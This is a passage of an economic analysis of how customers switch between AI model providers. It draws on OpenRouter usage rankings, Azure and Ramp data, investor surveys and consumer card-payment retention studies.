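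New work has no old prompts to rewrite, so switching costs should affect it less. Taboga's figures show OpenRouter's weekly traffic growing fourteenfold between January 2025 and January 2026, so more than nine tenths of the later traffic was additional use. The closed models of the four leading US companies lost only two percentage points of share over that year. Some of the new work came from customers who already had tools set up for those models, but switching costs alone are unlikely to explain such a steady share. The models' share fell to 23% over the next six months, and cheaper or better open models are a more likely cause of such a rapid fall than a sudden collapse in switching costs.

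The choice of model also depends on the kind of work. *State of AI* finds that closed models kept the tasks most closely linked to revenue, while open models took cheaper, high-volume ones. A company may sensibly pay six times as much per token for a closed model if a mistake would lose it a customer. Demirer and colleagues also attribute the premium to differences between models that intelligence scores don't measure.

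Verint's experience is more direct evidence of switching costs. The Qwen model it chose was cheaper and more accurate than Claude 3 Haiku, yet Verint switched only as Haiku's retirement approached. It could probably have saved some of that money earlier. For customers who spend heavily, unmeasured quality seems to account for more of the premium than switching costs do, but switching costs seem to delay changes that would already save money.

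### Lindy's move to DeepSeek

Before it changed models, Lindy, a startup that sells an AI assistant for email and calendars, was paying Anthropic more than it paid its staff of over two dozen, its chief executive, Flo Crivello, told NPR in *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models* (2026). *Migrating from Claude to DeepSeek*, by Škvorc, a Lindy engineer, reports that the company moved most of its traffic from Claude and Gemini to DeepSeek's V4 Flash model, although Crivello had announced that all of it had gone to DeepSeek V4. Lindy kept Claude Sonnet for harder tasks and for users who select it. Costs on the routes that moved fell by about 90%.

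With a 90% saving, the firm in the worked example would recover its $150,000 in two months. Lindy's move therefore shows that a very large saving can overcome switching costs, but it doesn't show that a 30% saving would have been enough.

Škvorc writes that changing the model's name was easy and that the work was in proving users would still trust the assistant. The engineers replayed real tasks on several models and used an automatic tool to tune the prompts until DeepSeek's scores roughly matched those of the old set-up. They then moved a small share of users and watched for weeks to see whether people used the product less. They also found the same open model could score differently depending on which company hosted it.

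An earlier candidate, Kimi K2.5, did well in the offline tests but failed almost immediately with real users. One of them compared the change to brain surgery. Nagle and Yue's method would count a model like that as a missed saving wherever it was cheaper and scored higher than a closed model. Their $24.8 billion in missed savings therefore probably includes some that customers were right to pass up.

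Crivello has said that Lindy would go back to Claude if Anthropic cut its prices, according to The Decoder's *AI startup Lindy ditched Claude entirely for Deepseek, saving millions*. Returning should cost less than leaving did, because Lindy already knows how to work with Claude and now has tests it can run on any maker's next model. Farrell and Klemperer distinguish the cost of learning to use a seller's product, which a customer doesn't incur again when it returns, from transaction costs, which recur with every move.

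## How quickly usage moves from old models to new ones

Lindy spent weeks checking that DeepSeek could replace Claude. On OpenRouter, developers can try another model by changing its name in their code, so usage there can move much faster. In December 2025, Demirer and colleagues published the fullest study of how usage moves between models. They compared OpenRouter's users with a very different group, companies that rent models through Microsoft's Azure cloud.

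### Two groups of customers

The data come from OpenRouter's public pages, including old copies from the Internet Archive. They include each model's daily tokens from January 2025 and some prices from as early as July 2023. OpenRouter also sorts a random sample of requests by type of work, such as programming or translation, and publishes the results. The pages have little information about individual customers beyond the twenty largest users of each model.

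These customers are unusual. Most build apps, and many work at young companies. In late 2025, nearly half of their tokens went to programming and about 15% to role-play, in which the model acts as a character. A few applications also account for much of the traffic. In Fradkin's data for one week of April 2025, two coding tools, Cline and Roo Code, used about 546 billion tokens, roughly 30% of the platform's total. If either tool changed its default model, that could look like a shift in the whole market.

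The Azure data record each firm's daily use of each model from July 2023 to June 2025. These firms are probably larger and better established than OpenRouter's users, and Azure has far more traffic. Microsoft's service processed 100 trillion tokens in the second quarter of 2025, about as many as OpenRouter handled in the whole year. But almost all the widely used models on Azure were OpenAI's, and the service offered neither Claude nor Gemini at the time. The 2026 version of the study in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* (Demirer and colleagues) uses only OpenRouter data, so the Azure results appear only in the earlier working paper.

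### The turnover of 2025

The ten most-used models of December 2025 handled about 60% of OpenRouter's tokens, though none had existed in February. The working paper's introduction puts their share at 20% "four months ago", while its body puts it at about 30% in September. Both figures can be right, since four months before December is August and the models were spreading quickly. The September figure is the better one to use because its date is clearer.

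A second discrepancy, harder to explain than the first, is in the open-weight share of tokens. The introduction describes the share as "consistently below 30%", but in the body it rises from 25% in January to 45% in August and falls back to 25% by December. The body's figures are safer to use because they describe the plotted data and fit the introduction's own statement that open models gained ground until August.

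The top-ten result somewhat exaggerates displacement because OpenRouter was growing so fast. A model whose usage stayed the same from April to December would have kept only about a quarter of its April share. Still, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 dominated the platform in early and mid-2025 but had negligible shares by December, a drop that growth alone is unlikely to explain.

Model makers' shares rose and fell almost as sharply. Anthropic's share peaked at 50% in early 2025, Google's passed 40% by the middle of the year, and DeepSeek's reached 20%. Late in the year, xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 ranked first in OpenRouter's *AI Model Rankings* (2025) with 29.9% of tokens, three times the share of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in second.

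### Replacing an old model or adding new use

Fradkin studied three releases in early 2025 and found that use of a new model jumps in the first days, levels off within a few weeks, and grows more slowly afterwards. This held for an expensive model (Claude 3.7 Sonnet), a cheap one (Gemini 2.0 Flash) and the first Google model to top many benchmarks (Gemini 2.5 Pro). But the data stop on 11 April, at most 17 days after Gemini 2.5 Pro first appeared, which is too soon to know where its use would settle.

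The three releases differed in where their use came from. Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced its predecessor almost token for token, and Claude 4 Sonnet later took over much of Claude 3.7's use. Prices help explain why, since Anthropic launched the two models at nearly identical prices and makers of closed models rarely discount an old version when a new one arrives. Weighted by use, closed models changed price in 0.9% of Demirer and colleagues' weekly observations, compared with 10.5% for open ones. Claude customers who stayed on the old version therefore avoided the work of testing the new one but saved no money.

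Azure's customers also moved quickly from older models when OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. The share of firms using the two most popular existing models had been fairly flat, but it immediately began to fall steeply. These firms had not chosen a marketplace built for switching between models, so this is some of the best evidence that new versions also replace old ones quickly outside such marketplaces.

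Google released Gemini 2.0 Flash in February 2025 as a fast, cheap model without frontier abilities. It was soon used more than any of the models Fradkin compared it with, including Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, but use of those models did not fall at the time. Both studies conclude that Gemini 2.0 Flash expanded the market.

That conclusion is less certain than the one about Claude. Demirer and colleagues also plotted OpenRouter's total traffic against release dates, and the total stayed close to its trend after every major release except Grok Code Fast 1. If Gemini 2.0 Flash had brought in a lot of extra work, the total should have risen faster than before. Gemini 2.0 Flash may instead have taken growth that other models would have had.

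Grok Code Fast 1 is a better example of added use, because total traffic jumped when it came out. But given xAI's subsidies and free offers, some of the added use may have been for work that nobody would have paid for.

Lower prices alone probably don't produce jumps of this size. Demirer and colleagues compared companies that host the same open-weight model and estimated that a 10% lower price is associated with about 11% more tokens. Some of that increase is usage that moved from other hosts, partly because OpenRouter automatically routes requests to cheaper ones. A price cut across the whole market would therefore raise total use by less, at least in the short run. The effect could be larger over a year or more, since firms need time to find new uses for a cheap model.

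### Why most use stays below the frontier

In December 2025, about 90% of OpenRouter's tokens went to models that scored below 0.6 on the Intelligence Index, which the study scales from 0 to 1. The best available model scored above 0.7. Usage moved to better models during the year, but most of it stayed well below the top. The median token in December came from a model scoring 0.44, up from 0.3 in January.

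One reason is that many tasks don't need the best model. Programmers used models with an average score of 0.51, while people who wanted translations used models averaging 0.32. Prices varied even more. The models used for search engine optimisation (getting web pages to rank higher in search results) cost an average of $1.40 per million input tokens, compared with $0.17 for translation and $0.16 for legal work.

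Customers can also save a lot of money without accepting a lower score. Prices for models with nearly the same score differed by up to a factor of 100, and open-weight models cost about 87% less than closed models with the same measured intelligence. Customers who are satisfied with a cheap model have little reason to care which expensive model leads the benchmarks.

The speed of replacement also varied by task. Programmers moved from Claude 3.5 to Claude 3.7, then to Claude 4 and 4.5, each time immediately after the release. Legal users also adopted new models quickly, even though they paid very little. This shows that quick replacement isn't confined to customers who want the most capable model, since a cheap new model can also replace a cheap old one. People asking trivia questions or writing marketing copy had not yet moved to Gemini 2.5, the latest version of the model they used most.

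Programming made up 60% of Anthropic's use on OpenRouter and 45% of xAI's, according to the investor Tunguz (2025). A maker that depends this heavily on programming has more to gain from a good release and more to lose if a rival's is better.

Within a single type of work, one or two makers often dominate. Economists measure this concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squared percentage shares, which is 10,000 for a monopoly and 2,500 for four equal companies. Translation scored close to 8,000, about what two makers with 89% and 11% of the use would produce. Programming, health and marketing scored between 3,000 and 5,000. High concentration doesn't mean the leader is entrenched, since the leader in programming has changed rapidly.

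Customers also seem reluctant to switch between open and closed models. Lisk (2026), in *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market*, estimated how demand for 53 models responded to prices between August 2025 and February 2026. When the price of one model rose by 10%, use of another model in the same group (open or closed) rose by about 1.3% on average, while use of a model in the other group rose by less than 0.1%.

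The larger of these two responses is about 15 times the smaller. Even considerable error would not eliminate that gap, but the exact figure is unreliable. Prices of individual models hardly changed, so Lisk had to combine each maker's models into broader products, such as its flagship or its budget models. The result also depends on the assumed size of the market outside OpenRouter. Under one assumption the factor rises to 52, and under another Lisk's model breaks down. Lisk tested only the division between open and closed models, so a division by task or price might fit the data just as well.

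### Firms that use several models

A firm that already pays for two models can shift work between them without much preparation. On Azure, the share of firms using more than one model in a month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to nearly 50% in mid-2025. Most of these firms still concentrated over 90% of their use on a single model, although a substantial minority used a second one for at least 15%. Demirer and colleagues conclude that most firms were experimenting, not assigning different models to different jobs.

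The Azure figures count a firm as multihoming if it uses more than one model, even if all of them come from the same maker. A firm that used GPT-4o for hard questions and the smaller GPT-4o mini for easy ones would count, as would a firm halfway through replacing one version with the next. The rise to 50% is therefore weak evidence that firms were keeping a rival maker's models in reserve.

On OpenRouter, Fradkin found a more even mix of model makers within applications. Claude 3.7 Sonnet led in both Cline and Roo Code in April 2025, with Gemini 2.5 Pro a strong second, and DeepSeek's models also had substantial use. But thousands of people use each of these tools and choose their own models, so an even mix could arise if each person used only one model and they disagreed about which was best.

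### The rankings in late 2026

Turnover was even quicker in the autumn of 2026. Of the ten most-used models in OpenRouter's *AI Model Rankings* (2026) for the week to 15 September, only two remained in OpenRouter's ranking for the second week of November.

| Top ten in mid-September | Trillion tokens a week | Same maker's models in the November top ten |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna (OpenAI) | 17.4 | GPT-6 Luna |
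| Hy4 preview (Tencent) | 13.6 | Hy4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 | 11.5 | V4.1 Flash, V4.1 Flash 1017 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash (Z.ai) | 11.4 | GLM 5.3 Flash |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 8.0 | V4.1 Flash, V4.1 Flash 1017 |
| MiMo-V2.5 (Xiaomi) | 8.0 | None |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash 0423 | 4.3 | V4.1 Flash, V4.1 Flash 1017 |
| Hy3 (Tencent) | 4.3 | Hy4 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra, free version (Nvidia) | 3.4 | None |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 2.4 | None |

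Five of the eight models that dropped out had a newer version from the same maker in the November list. But a newer version doesn't always take over the old one's use. GPT-6 Luna handled 7.1 trillion tokens in the November week, and GPT-5.6 Luna must have handled less than the tenth-placed model's 4.4 trillion. Together they handled at least 5.9 trillion fewer tokens than GPT-5.6 Luna had in September. Some of that use may have moved to other OpenAI models, but some customers probably left.

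None of the ten most-used models in September was among the ten highest-scoring models that OpenRouter listed on the same page. By November, Claude Opus 5.5 had reached seventh place in usage, with about an eighth as many tokens as the leader, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017.

DeepSeek's model came out in mid-October and quickly overtook its predecessor in usage. Chu's *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* (2026) gives figures for the week before the release, and Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) gives figures for a week in November.

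| Trillion tokens a week | 5–11 October | 16–22 November |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 41 | 15 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 | 0 | 65 |
| All other models | 131 | 130 |
| Total | 172 | 210 |

The old version lost 26 trillion tokens and the new one gained 65 trillion, so at most 40% of the new model's use could have come from its predecessor. Total use of all other models stayed level, but it might have grown without the release, since most of the platform had been growing for two years.

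This model's usage also took longer to stabilize than that of Fradkin's three models. It handled 33.6 trillion tokens in its first full week, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Ranks First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). Its weekly total reached 100 trillion in the sixth week, then fell to 86 trillion in the seventh.

### The rise of Chinese models

In the first week of December 2025, the nine most-used models on OpenRouter all came from xAI, Anthropic or Google. A year later, seven of the top ten were Chinese. 刘 (2026) calculated in *DeepSeek刷新纪录！中国大模型周调用量是海外模型9倍* that Chinese models handled nine times as many tokens as American ones in the last full week of November 2026.

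That comparison covers only the top ten models. The seven Chinese models had 66% of all tokens and the three American ones 7%, which leaves 27% for hundreds of smaller models. The Chinese lead would shrink to less than two to one if all of those were American, and grow to nearly thirteen to one if all were Chinese.

Among US companies on OpenRouter, Chinese models' share of tokens rose from under 10% in early 2025 to about 58% in July 2026, according to 华尔街见闻's *接近六成，三倍于年初！美企对中国模型使用量激增*, so new Chinese customers do not explain the change. The Chinese share overtook the American share in March 2026, just after the end of the period in which Lisk had found little movement between open and closed models. Customers may have given the Chinese models mostly new work, or the price gap may have become large enough to make them switch. *DeepSeek V4 Is Earning Agentic Token Share* reports that by mid-2026,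 a million output tokens cost $0.18 from the cheapest host of DeepSeek V4 Flash and $30 from GPT-5.5.

The autumn figures suggest that Chinese models on OpenRouter grew more by adding new usage than by taking it from American models. American models in the top ten handled 21.8 trillion tokens in the second week of September, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Top US Rivals in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). In the first week of December they handled 21.3 trillion, while OpenRouter's total had risen from 127 trillion to 235 trillion.

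The Chinese lead looks much smaller by other measures. 刘 (2026), in *中国大模型调用量连续32周霸榜，DeepSeek拿下两项第一*, reports that the four leading American makers received 46.9% of OpenRouter's requests in the first week of December and the four leading Chinese makers 43.9%. The platform handled 8.16 billion requests that week, compared with about 1.1 billion a year before. Tokens grew about 38-fold over that year, so the average request became five times as long, rising from roughly 5,600 tokens to 29,000. Agents that reread a long history at every step could account for much of this increase. A model popular with such agents rises in the token ranking faster than it gains customers.

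Chinese models had about 65% of OpenRouter's tokens in September but only 30% of the revenue, according to 东方财富网's *中国大模型狂揽Token消耗量65% 机构解读反超美国原因* (2026), so customers paid less than a quarter as much per token for them as for other models. In November, Claude Opus 5.5 accounted for 22% of spending on writing code and DeepSeek's leading model for 5.2%, according to 刘's *中国大模型调用量连续30周第一！DeepSeek霸榜五周* (2026).

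Spending has also been steadier than token use. Anthropic led Google in spending on OpenRouter throughout 2026 until Google overtook it on 30 November, according to EconoTimes' *Google Models Take First 2026 Spending Lead Over Anthropic on OpenRouter* (2026). By then, first place in tokens had passed from xAI to a series of other makers. In November 2025, xAI had the most-used model on the platform. By November 2026, it was no longer among the nine makers named in OpenRouter's chart of requests, so its share of requests can't have been more than 2.3%.

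### Is OpenRouter typical?

OpenRouter's figures leave out most of the market, including use through the model makers' own APIs, cloud companies and consumer apps such as ChatGPT, as well as models that firms run themselves. Fradkin notes that Cursor, a popular coding application, is also missing.

The customers in OpenRouter's data are likely to switch models more often than others. A developer who expects to change models has a good reason to use a router. One who has settled on Claude can avoid the 5.5% fee by buying directly from Anthropic, and their usage then no longer appears in the data. AI companies also use the platform to test unreleased models under false names. One of these, Crouton Alpha, came eighth in OpenRouter's ranking for the second week of November 2026. Free versions also attract usage, some of which ends when the offer does.

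These biases mostly make turnover look faster than it is elsewhere, so evidence of customers keeping a model deserves more weight than evidence of customers switching. If even developers on OpenRouter kept using Claude 3.7 in large numbers after Claude 4 appeared, a bank with a long approval process would probably have kept it for longer.

Policymakers have little other evidence. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence Markets* (2026) describes leadership in AI as highly contested, with models staying at the frontier of quality and price for only a few months, but notes that market share data are hard to obtain. It cites Demirer and colleagues for the frequent changes at that frontier, so it does not independently confirm their OpenRouter findings.

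The quick move to GPT-4o on Azure suggests that established firms can replace a model version about as readily as start-ups do, at least when the new one comes from the same maker through the same cloud service. The Azure data cannot show whether those firms would have moved to Claude or Gemini as quickly, because Microsoft was not selling either.

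## How often customers change companies

Unlike the Azure data, payment records cover all makers, because a card statement or invoice shows which company was paid. But they can miss a switch, because a customer can keep paying one company after giving most of the work to another.

### Businesses that pay both leaders

OpenAI led early in Ramp's monthly count of US businesses that pay each AI company, but Anthropic overtook it in spring 2026. Kharazian's October figures also include SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), which makes Grok. The September figures are the October figures minus the monthly changes.

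| Share of Ramp's businesses paying | September 2026 | October 2026 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 43.7% | 44.8% | +1.1 |
| OpenAI | 40.6% | 40.6% | 0 |
| SpaceXAI | 4.1% | 6.3% | +2.2 |
| Any AI company | 55.8% | 56.8% | +1.0 |

In October, 56.8% of businesses paid for any AI, and the shares that paid each of the two leaders add up to 85.4%. At least 28.6% of businesses therefore paid both. The overlap is larger if some businesses paid only a third company, such as Google, but it can't exceed 40.6%, the share that paid OpenAI.

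At least 64% of Anthropic's customers also paid OpenAI, and at least 70% of OpenAI's also paid Anthropic. Anthropic's gain in customers in October roughly matched the growth in the number of businesses paying for AI, and OpenAI had no net loss.

SpaceXAI's gain was more than twice that growth. The share of businesses that paid for AI but not for SpaceXAI fell from 51.7% to 50.5%, so at least some existing AI customers started paying for Grok. Neither leader's count fell, so most of these customers probably added Grok to what they already had. Kharazian expects a three-way race, but one strong month is weak evidence for it.

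Counting customers can miss a change of supplier that spending would show. If a firm moves its programmers to Claude Code and leaves its sales staff on ChatGPT, OpenAI and Anthropic both still count it as a customer, though most of its money may now go to Anthropic. In October, spending on tokens grew by 2.1% at OpenAI and 0.5% at Anthropic, even though Anthropic was the company gaining customers.

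Just 1% of businesses account for 80% of what Ramp's customers spend on the two leaders. These are mostly venture-backed technology, finance and technical services companies. In October, firms in the top 1% by spending paid a median of $10,200 per employee, while the median firm paid $16.32, less than the price of one ordinary subscription. Kharazian finds that the biggest spenders are similar to one another, so they may well change suppliers at about the same time.

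Ramp's customers are not typical of American business. They chose a fairly new finance platform and are probably younger and more technical than the average firm. Engineering teams accounted for 72% of the spending that Ramp could assign to a department, which favours Anthropic because it is strong in programming. Customer service teams' share had risen from 0.8% in June to 13.3%, and Kharazian thinks their work suits cheaper, faster models. If that kind of use keeps growing, the ranking of AI companies among businesses could change even if no programmers switch.

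The most capable models (Opus, Fable, Sol and Astra) accounted for 69.5% of spending in October, slightly more than in September. On OpenRouter, most tokens go to models well below the frontier. The two measures differ partly because expensive models make up a much larger share of spending than of tokens. Still, the businesses that bring the leading companies the most revenue are paying for the most capable models, where a better model from a rival is a direct threat.

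### Two surveys with different leaders

Two investors' surveys of business customers differ on which company leads. Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, put Anthropic first, with 40% of spending on APIs in 2025. In the survey that Wang and colleagues published in January 2026, Andreessen Horowitz, which has invested in OpenAI, put OpenAI first, with about 56% of large companies' spending on models.

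Both results could be right. Menlo's figure covers only API spending, so it leaves out the ChatGPT subscriptions that companies buy for their staff. Suppose a company spends $40 on APIs, including $16 with Anthropic and $12 with OpenAI. It also spends $60 on chat subscriptions, including $44 with OpenAI. Anthropic then leads API spending with 40%, while OpenAI leads total spending with 56%. If the executives who answered Andreessen Horowitz's survey counted subscriptions, this difference could explain most of the gap.

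The results also depend on which companies were surveyed. Wang and colleagues chose firms with at least $500 million in annual revenue and left out AI coding startups, which are likely to be heavy buyers of Claude. The respondents came from a database, not a random sample, and Andreessen Horowitz warns that they may be further ahead with AI than most companies. Wang and colleagues checked the results against a separate panel of about 1,000 medium-sized and large companies, of which around 85% used OpenAI and nearly 55% used Anthropic. The panel supports OpenAI's lead in customers at the time, but it provides little evidence about spending and predates Anthropic overtaking OpenAI in Ramp's data.

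Based on the panel's figures, at least 40% of its companies used both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. In the survey, 78% of companies had OpenAI's models in production and 44% had Anthropic's, so at least 22% had both. 81% of the surveyed companies were using or testing three or more model families, up from 68% less than a year earlier.

A company can buy from several AI makers even if each of its programs uses only one maker's models. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) finds that only 35.8% of applications on OpenRouter used two or more models in the latest month of data, which runs to April 2026. The median application sent all its tokens to one model. A bank might use one maker's model to answer customers and another's to check code, and still face the full cost of testing a replacement for either. Paying several makers makes it easier to get a new supplier approved,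 but it doesn't make each job easy to move to another model.

In the Andreessen Horowitz survey, OpenAI led in the uses that companies adopted earliest, including general chatbots, internal document search and customer support. Anthropic led in software development and data analysis, where executives said its models had improved rapidly since late 2024. Some OpenAI customers kept older models that worked well enough, and Wang and colleagues conclude from this that switching costs are rising and that an early foothold is becoming more valuable.

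Yet the same survey found that Anthropic had gained more ground than any other maker since May 2025. Both findings make sense if companies leave working systems alone and give new work to whichever maker is best at the time. The leading maker can then keep nearly all its customers and still fall behind, as the theory of switching costs predicts for a growing market.

### How long consumers keep paying

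Individuals have fewer systems to convert than businesses do, and they can cancel after a month. *Competition in Generative AI* (Egan, Russel and colleagues, 2026) provides the fullest evidence on them. It uses US credit and debit card records from January 2021 to April 2026, covering 174 million consumers and 114 billion transactions. Each purchase carries an anonymous customer number, so the records show when someone started paying for Claude and whether they stopped paying for ChatGPT.

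In April 2026, 2.9% of these consumers paid at least one of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, including 2.4% who paid OpenAI and 0.5% who paid Anthropic. People earning more than $200,000 a year were 1.7 times as likely to pay as those earning under $50,000. Nearly all subscribers had basic plans costing $30 a month or less.

The payments company Fiserv supplied the records. The main analysis counts a person only in months with at least 20 transactions, so that the card is probably the one they mainly use (Nordqvist, 2026, *Paid AI customers switch providers as new models appear*). This leaves 82 million people. One of the researchers is a paid consultant to Fiserv, but this gives no obvious reason to favour any AI company. The 2.9% is close to the Bank of America Institute's (2026) finding that roughly 3% of the bank's customer households pay for AI.

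Between 20% and 45% of subscribers were still paying a year after their first payment, depending on the company. *Harvard Study* (Faisal, 2026) gives retention figures at several points for OpenAI and approximate figures for Anthropic. The monthly losses in the table are averages calculated from these figures.

| Months after first payment | OpenAI: still paying | OpenAI: monthly loss since previous row | Anthropic: still paying | Anthropic: monthly loss since previous row |
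|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77% | 23% | 65% | 35% |
| 3 | 65% | 8% | 50% | 12% |
| 6 | 55% | 5% | 40% | 7% |
| 12 | 45% | 3% | 30% | 5% |

Most customers who leave do so early. Nearly a quarter of OpenAI's new subscribers had left after one month, but of those still paying after six months, about 82% were still paying after twelve. Many people seem to try a subscription and decide against it, while a smaller group stays. Because the least interested subscribers leave first, losses would slow over time even if nobody grew more loyal.

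Sina's *哈佛研究揭开AI付费真相* (2026) puts one-year retention at about 33% for xAI and 25% for Google. The lowest figure in the summary of the Harvard study it covers is 20%, so Google's retention may be a few points lower than Sina reports. By comparison, Netflix and Spotify keep close to 70% of subscribers for a year.

*Harvard finds just 2.9% of Americans pay for AI* (Lisa, 2026) makes a less useful comparison, to business software, where median retention is 91%. That figure measures revenue from existing customers, so a software company could lose half its customers in a year and still keep 91% of its revenue if the ones that left were small. Lisa does say that the two kinds of business aren't directly comparable.

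Retention of 45% also doesn't mean that rivals took the other 55% of subscribers, because people can cancel without changing companies. Someone who pays for ChatGPT for two months to finish a thesis and then returns to the free version is no longer a subscriber but still uses ChatGPT. Faisal notes that the records may miss subscriptions bought through Apple's or Google's app stores, so a customer who moved to app-store billing could look like one who left.

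Sina reports that when OpenAI or Anthropic released a stronger model, the rate at which the company won customers from competitors or secured renewals rose by about 25% that month and was still 23% higher the next. These are relative increases, so a company that normally won 4 of every 100 customers it could have won from rivals would win 5 after a 25% rise. Releases influence some customers, but most subscribers don't change companies each time a different model tops the benchmarks.

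App-store data summarised by the University of Maryland suggest even less direct displacement, because the whole category tends to grow around big launches. Payments show more rivalry than downloads do, probably because a second free app costs nothing, whereas a second subscription costs another $20 a month.

### A taste for AI or a taste for one company

Suppose many people who pay for ChatGPT also pay for Claude. They may like AI and want every service available, or the two services may be more useful together. A better Claude helps ChatGPT if the services complement each other, but could draw customers away from ChatGPT if people want only one good assistant.

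With 2.4% of consumers paying OpenAI and 0.5% paying Anthropic, about 1 in 8,000 would pay both if the two decisions were unrelated. A larger overlap shows that the decisions are related, but not why.

To separate the explanations, Egan and colleagues adapted a model that the economist Matthew Gentzkow published in 2007. It treats the consumer as choosing among bundles: no subscription, one of the services, or several. In simplified form, the net value of a single service is

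value = taste for AI in general + taste for this company + quality − price.

A bundle of two services is worth the sum of their separate values plus an extra term, Γ. Γ is positive if each service makes the other more useful, and negative if they do much the same work, because the second then adds less for someone who already has the first.

A hypothetical consumer values ChatGPT at $35 a month and Claude at $32, and each costs $20. If Γ is zero, she buys both and comes out $27 ahead. If Γ is −$22, buying both leaves her only $5 ahead, compared with $15 for ChatGPT alone and $12 for Claude alone, so she buys only ChatGPT. If a new version of Claude then raises its value to her by $5, Claude alone would leave her $17 ahead, and she would switch.

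Her taste for AI is strong in both cases, but she values ChatGPT just $3 a month more than Claude. OpenAI loses a customer to the new version of Claude when Γ is −$22, but would have lost nothing to it if Γ were zero.

One month's records can't show whether someone has two subscriptions because of a shared taste or a positive Γ. Records that follow the same person over time help. A person who pays for ChatGPT in spring and Claude in autumn, but seldom for both at once, appears to want AI and to regard the services as substitutes. Someone who cares about only one company would more often return to it or stop paying for AI.

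Egan and colleagues find that people differ a great deal in how much they want AI and much less in which company they want it from. They also find that consumers increasingly treat the services as substitutes. This fits the decline in multihoming. Paying consumers still commonly have more than one service, but less often than when each company's models could do fewer things.

Some people keep two subscriptions. One woman interviewed for Michigan Public's *What do you actually get when you pay for AI?* (2026) was paying a total of $40 a month for ChatGPT and Gemini, and expected to add Claude within a year. She said she loved technology, and people like her were probably more common among the earliest subscribers. Multihoming could therefore have declined partly because later customers were less enthusiastic, even if nobody's view of the services had changed. The model follows individuals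 and allows for differences in their taste for AI, which should correct some of this problem, but perhaps not all.

Large companies have been moving in the opposite direction, towards using more model families. They have many kinds of tasks and can assign a different model to each. An individual who pays for two subscriptions usually has one set of everyday questions and a personal budget.

**Price sensitivity.** The estimated price elasticity of demand is −4.6, according to Sina. Both Sina and Faisal translate this into a 46% fall in demand after a 10% price rise, which assumes a straight-line demand curve. If the elasticity stayed at −4.6 all along the curve, demand would fall by about 35%. The company's revenue would fall by roughly 41% in the first case and 29% in the second.

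The figure probably describes what happens if one company raises its price while its rivals keep theirs. If all of them charged 10% more, customers would have no cheaper equivalent to switch to, and fewer would cancel. Under the textbook rule, a company that ignored future growth would maximise its profit with a margin of 1/4.6, or about 22% of the price, which is a little over $4 on a $20 subscription. That is a fairly thin margin for a product that is so expensive to develop.

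The exact number is somewhat uncertain because it relies quite heavily on the model's assumptions. Rival companies' basic plans mostly cost about the same, so the records contain little evidence of how customers would respond to a big price change. The retention and release figures also support the broader finding that most subscribers are only weakly attached to one company.

Consumers supplied about 60% of OpenAI's revenue at the start of 2026 but only about 20% of Anthropic's, according to estimates that Egan and colleagues cite. A wave of consumer cancellations could therefore seriously hurt OpenAI but would do less damage to Anthropic.

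### Are subscriptions getting stickier?

The bank PNC tracked generative AI subscriptions through its customers' payments. Its *Consumer Health Check* (2026) for April reports that 2% of its households paid for generative AI and that subscriptions were "getting stickier". Subscribers had been paying for an average of 6.7 consecutive months in March 2026, up from 4.9 in 2024.

The average time that current subscribers have been paying can rise without any change in loyalty. If a service launched in early 2023, doubled its rate of new sign-ups every year, and always lost 10% of its subscribers a month, then at the end of the first year its subscribers would have been paying for an average of 4.7 months. The average would be 6.2 months after the second year and 6.5 after the third. It rises because nobody can have subscribed for longer than the service has existed.

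These figures are very close to PNC's, but a service that loses 10% of its customers a month keeps only 28% of them for a year, which is near the rate in the card records for Anthropic. PNC's average of nearly seven months and the low retention in the Fiserv data can therefore both be right.

This doesn't show that loyalty stayed the same. PNC's households may be finding more use for AI, and real subscribers don't all leave at a constant rate. A better test would compare how long people who first subscribed in 2024 kept paying with how long those who first subscribed in 2025 did. The average also depends on how the bank calculates it, since PNC's February edition had put it at 7.5 months, up from 4.4 at the start of 2024.

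### ChatGPT's lead and the people who pay nothing

If consumers see the services as close substitutes, ChatGPT's lead needs explaining. In April 2026, about five in six paying consumers in the Fiserv records were paying OpenAI, which also kept its subscribers better than the other three companies did. OpenAI started first, so it had more time to gather customers. Some of its advantage in retention could come from habit or stored conversations. It could also come from the kind of people it attracts, since someone who subscribes to Claude to try a new release may be the sort of person who will try something else the next month.

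According to Faisal, Anthropic's share of US buyers tripled between January and April 2026, after the release of Claude 4.6. In Britain, economists at Warwick, the London School of Economics and Imperial College tracked spending using bank and card records. *UK consumer spending on AI now over £1 billion per year* (University of Warwick, 2026) reports that ChatGPT's share of subscription spending billed directly to consumers fell from 74% in December 2025 to 53% in July 2026, while Claude's rose from 7% to 29%.

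Even a fall that large could have happened without people leaving ChatGPT. The number of British subscribers was roughly doubling each year, or growing about 50% in seven months. If total spending grew at the same rate, spending on ChatGPT rose by about 7% and spending on Claude multiplied by six. Part of Claude's gain came from customers choosing more expensive plans. As with businesses, Claude seems to have gained mostly from new spending, although some customers surely switched.

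The British study estimates that one in twenty adults pays for AI, well above the American figure of 2.9%. The British figure includes estimated purchases through app stores, which suggests that the American card records miss a fair number of subscribers, though the two countries may simply differ.

Card records leave out people who use chatbots without paying, a much larger group. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) estimate in *What is Generative AI Worth?* that 115 million American adults use AI chatbots, up from 98 million in 2025. Faisal estimates that about 6 million people pay, or roughly one user in nineteen. Egan and colleagues could therefore observe switching only among people who care enough about AI to spend money on it, and these people may follow new models more closely than other users do.

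Brynjolfsson and colleagues also asked people how much they would have to be paid to give up chatbots for a month. The median answer in March 2026 was $11.40, more than three times the figure for the previous summer but less than the price of an ordinary subscription. The mean was $124.50, so a minority value chatbots very highly. The typical user has little reason to pay for a chatbot or spend time comparing them.

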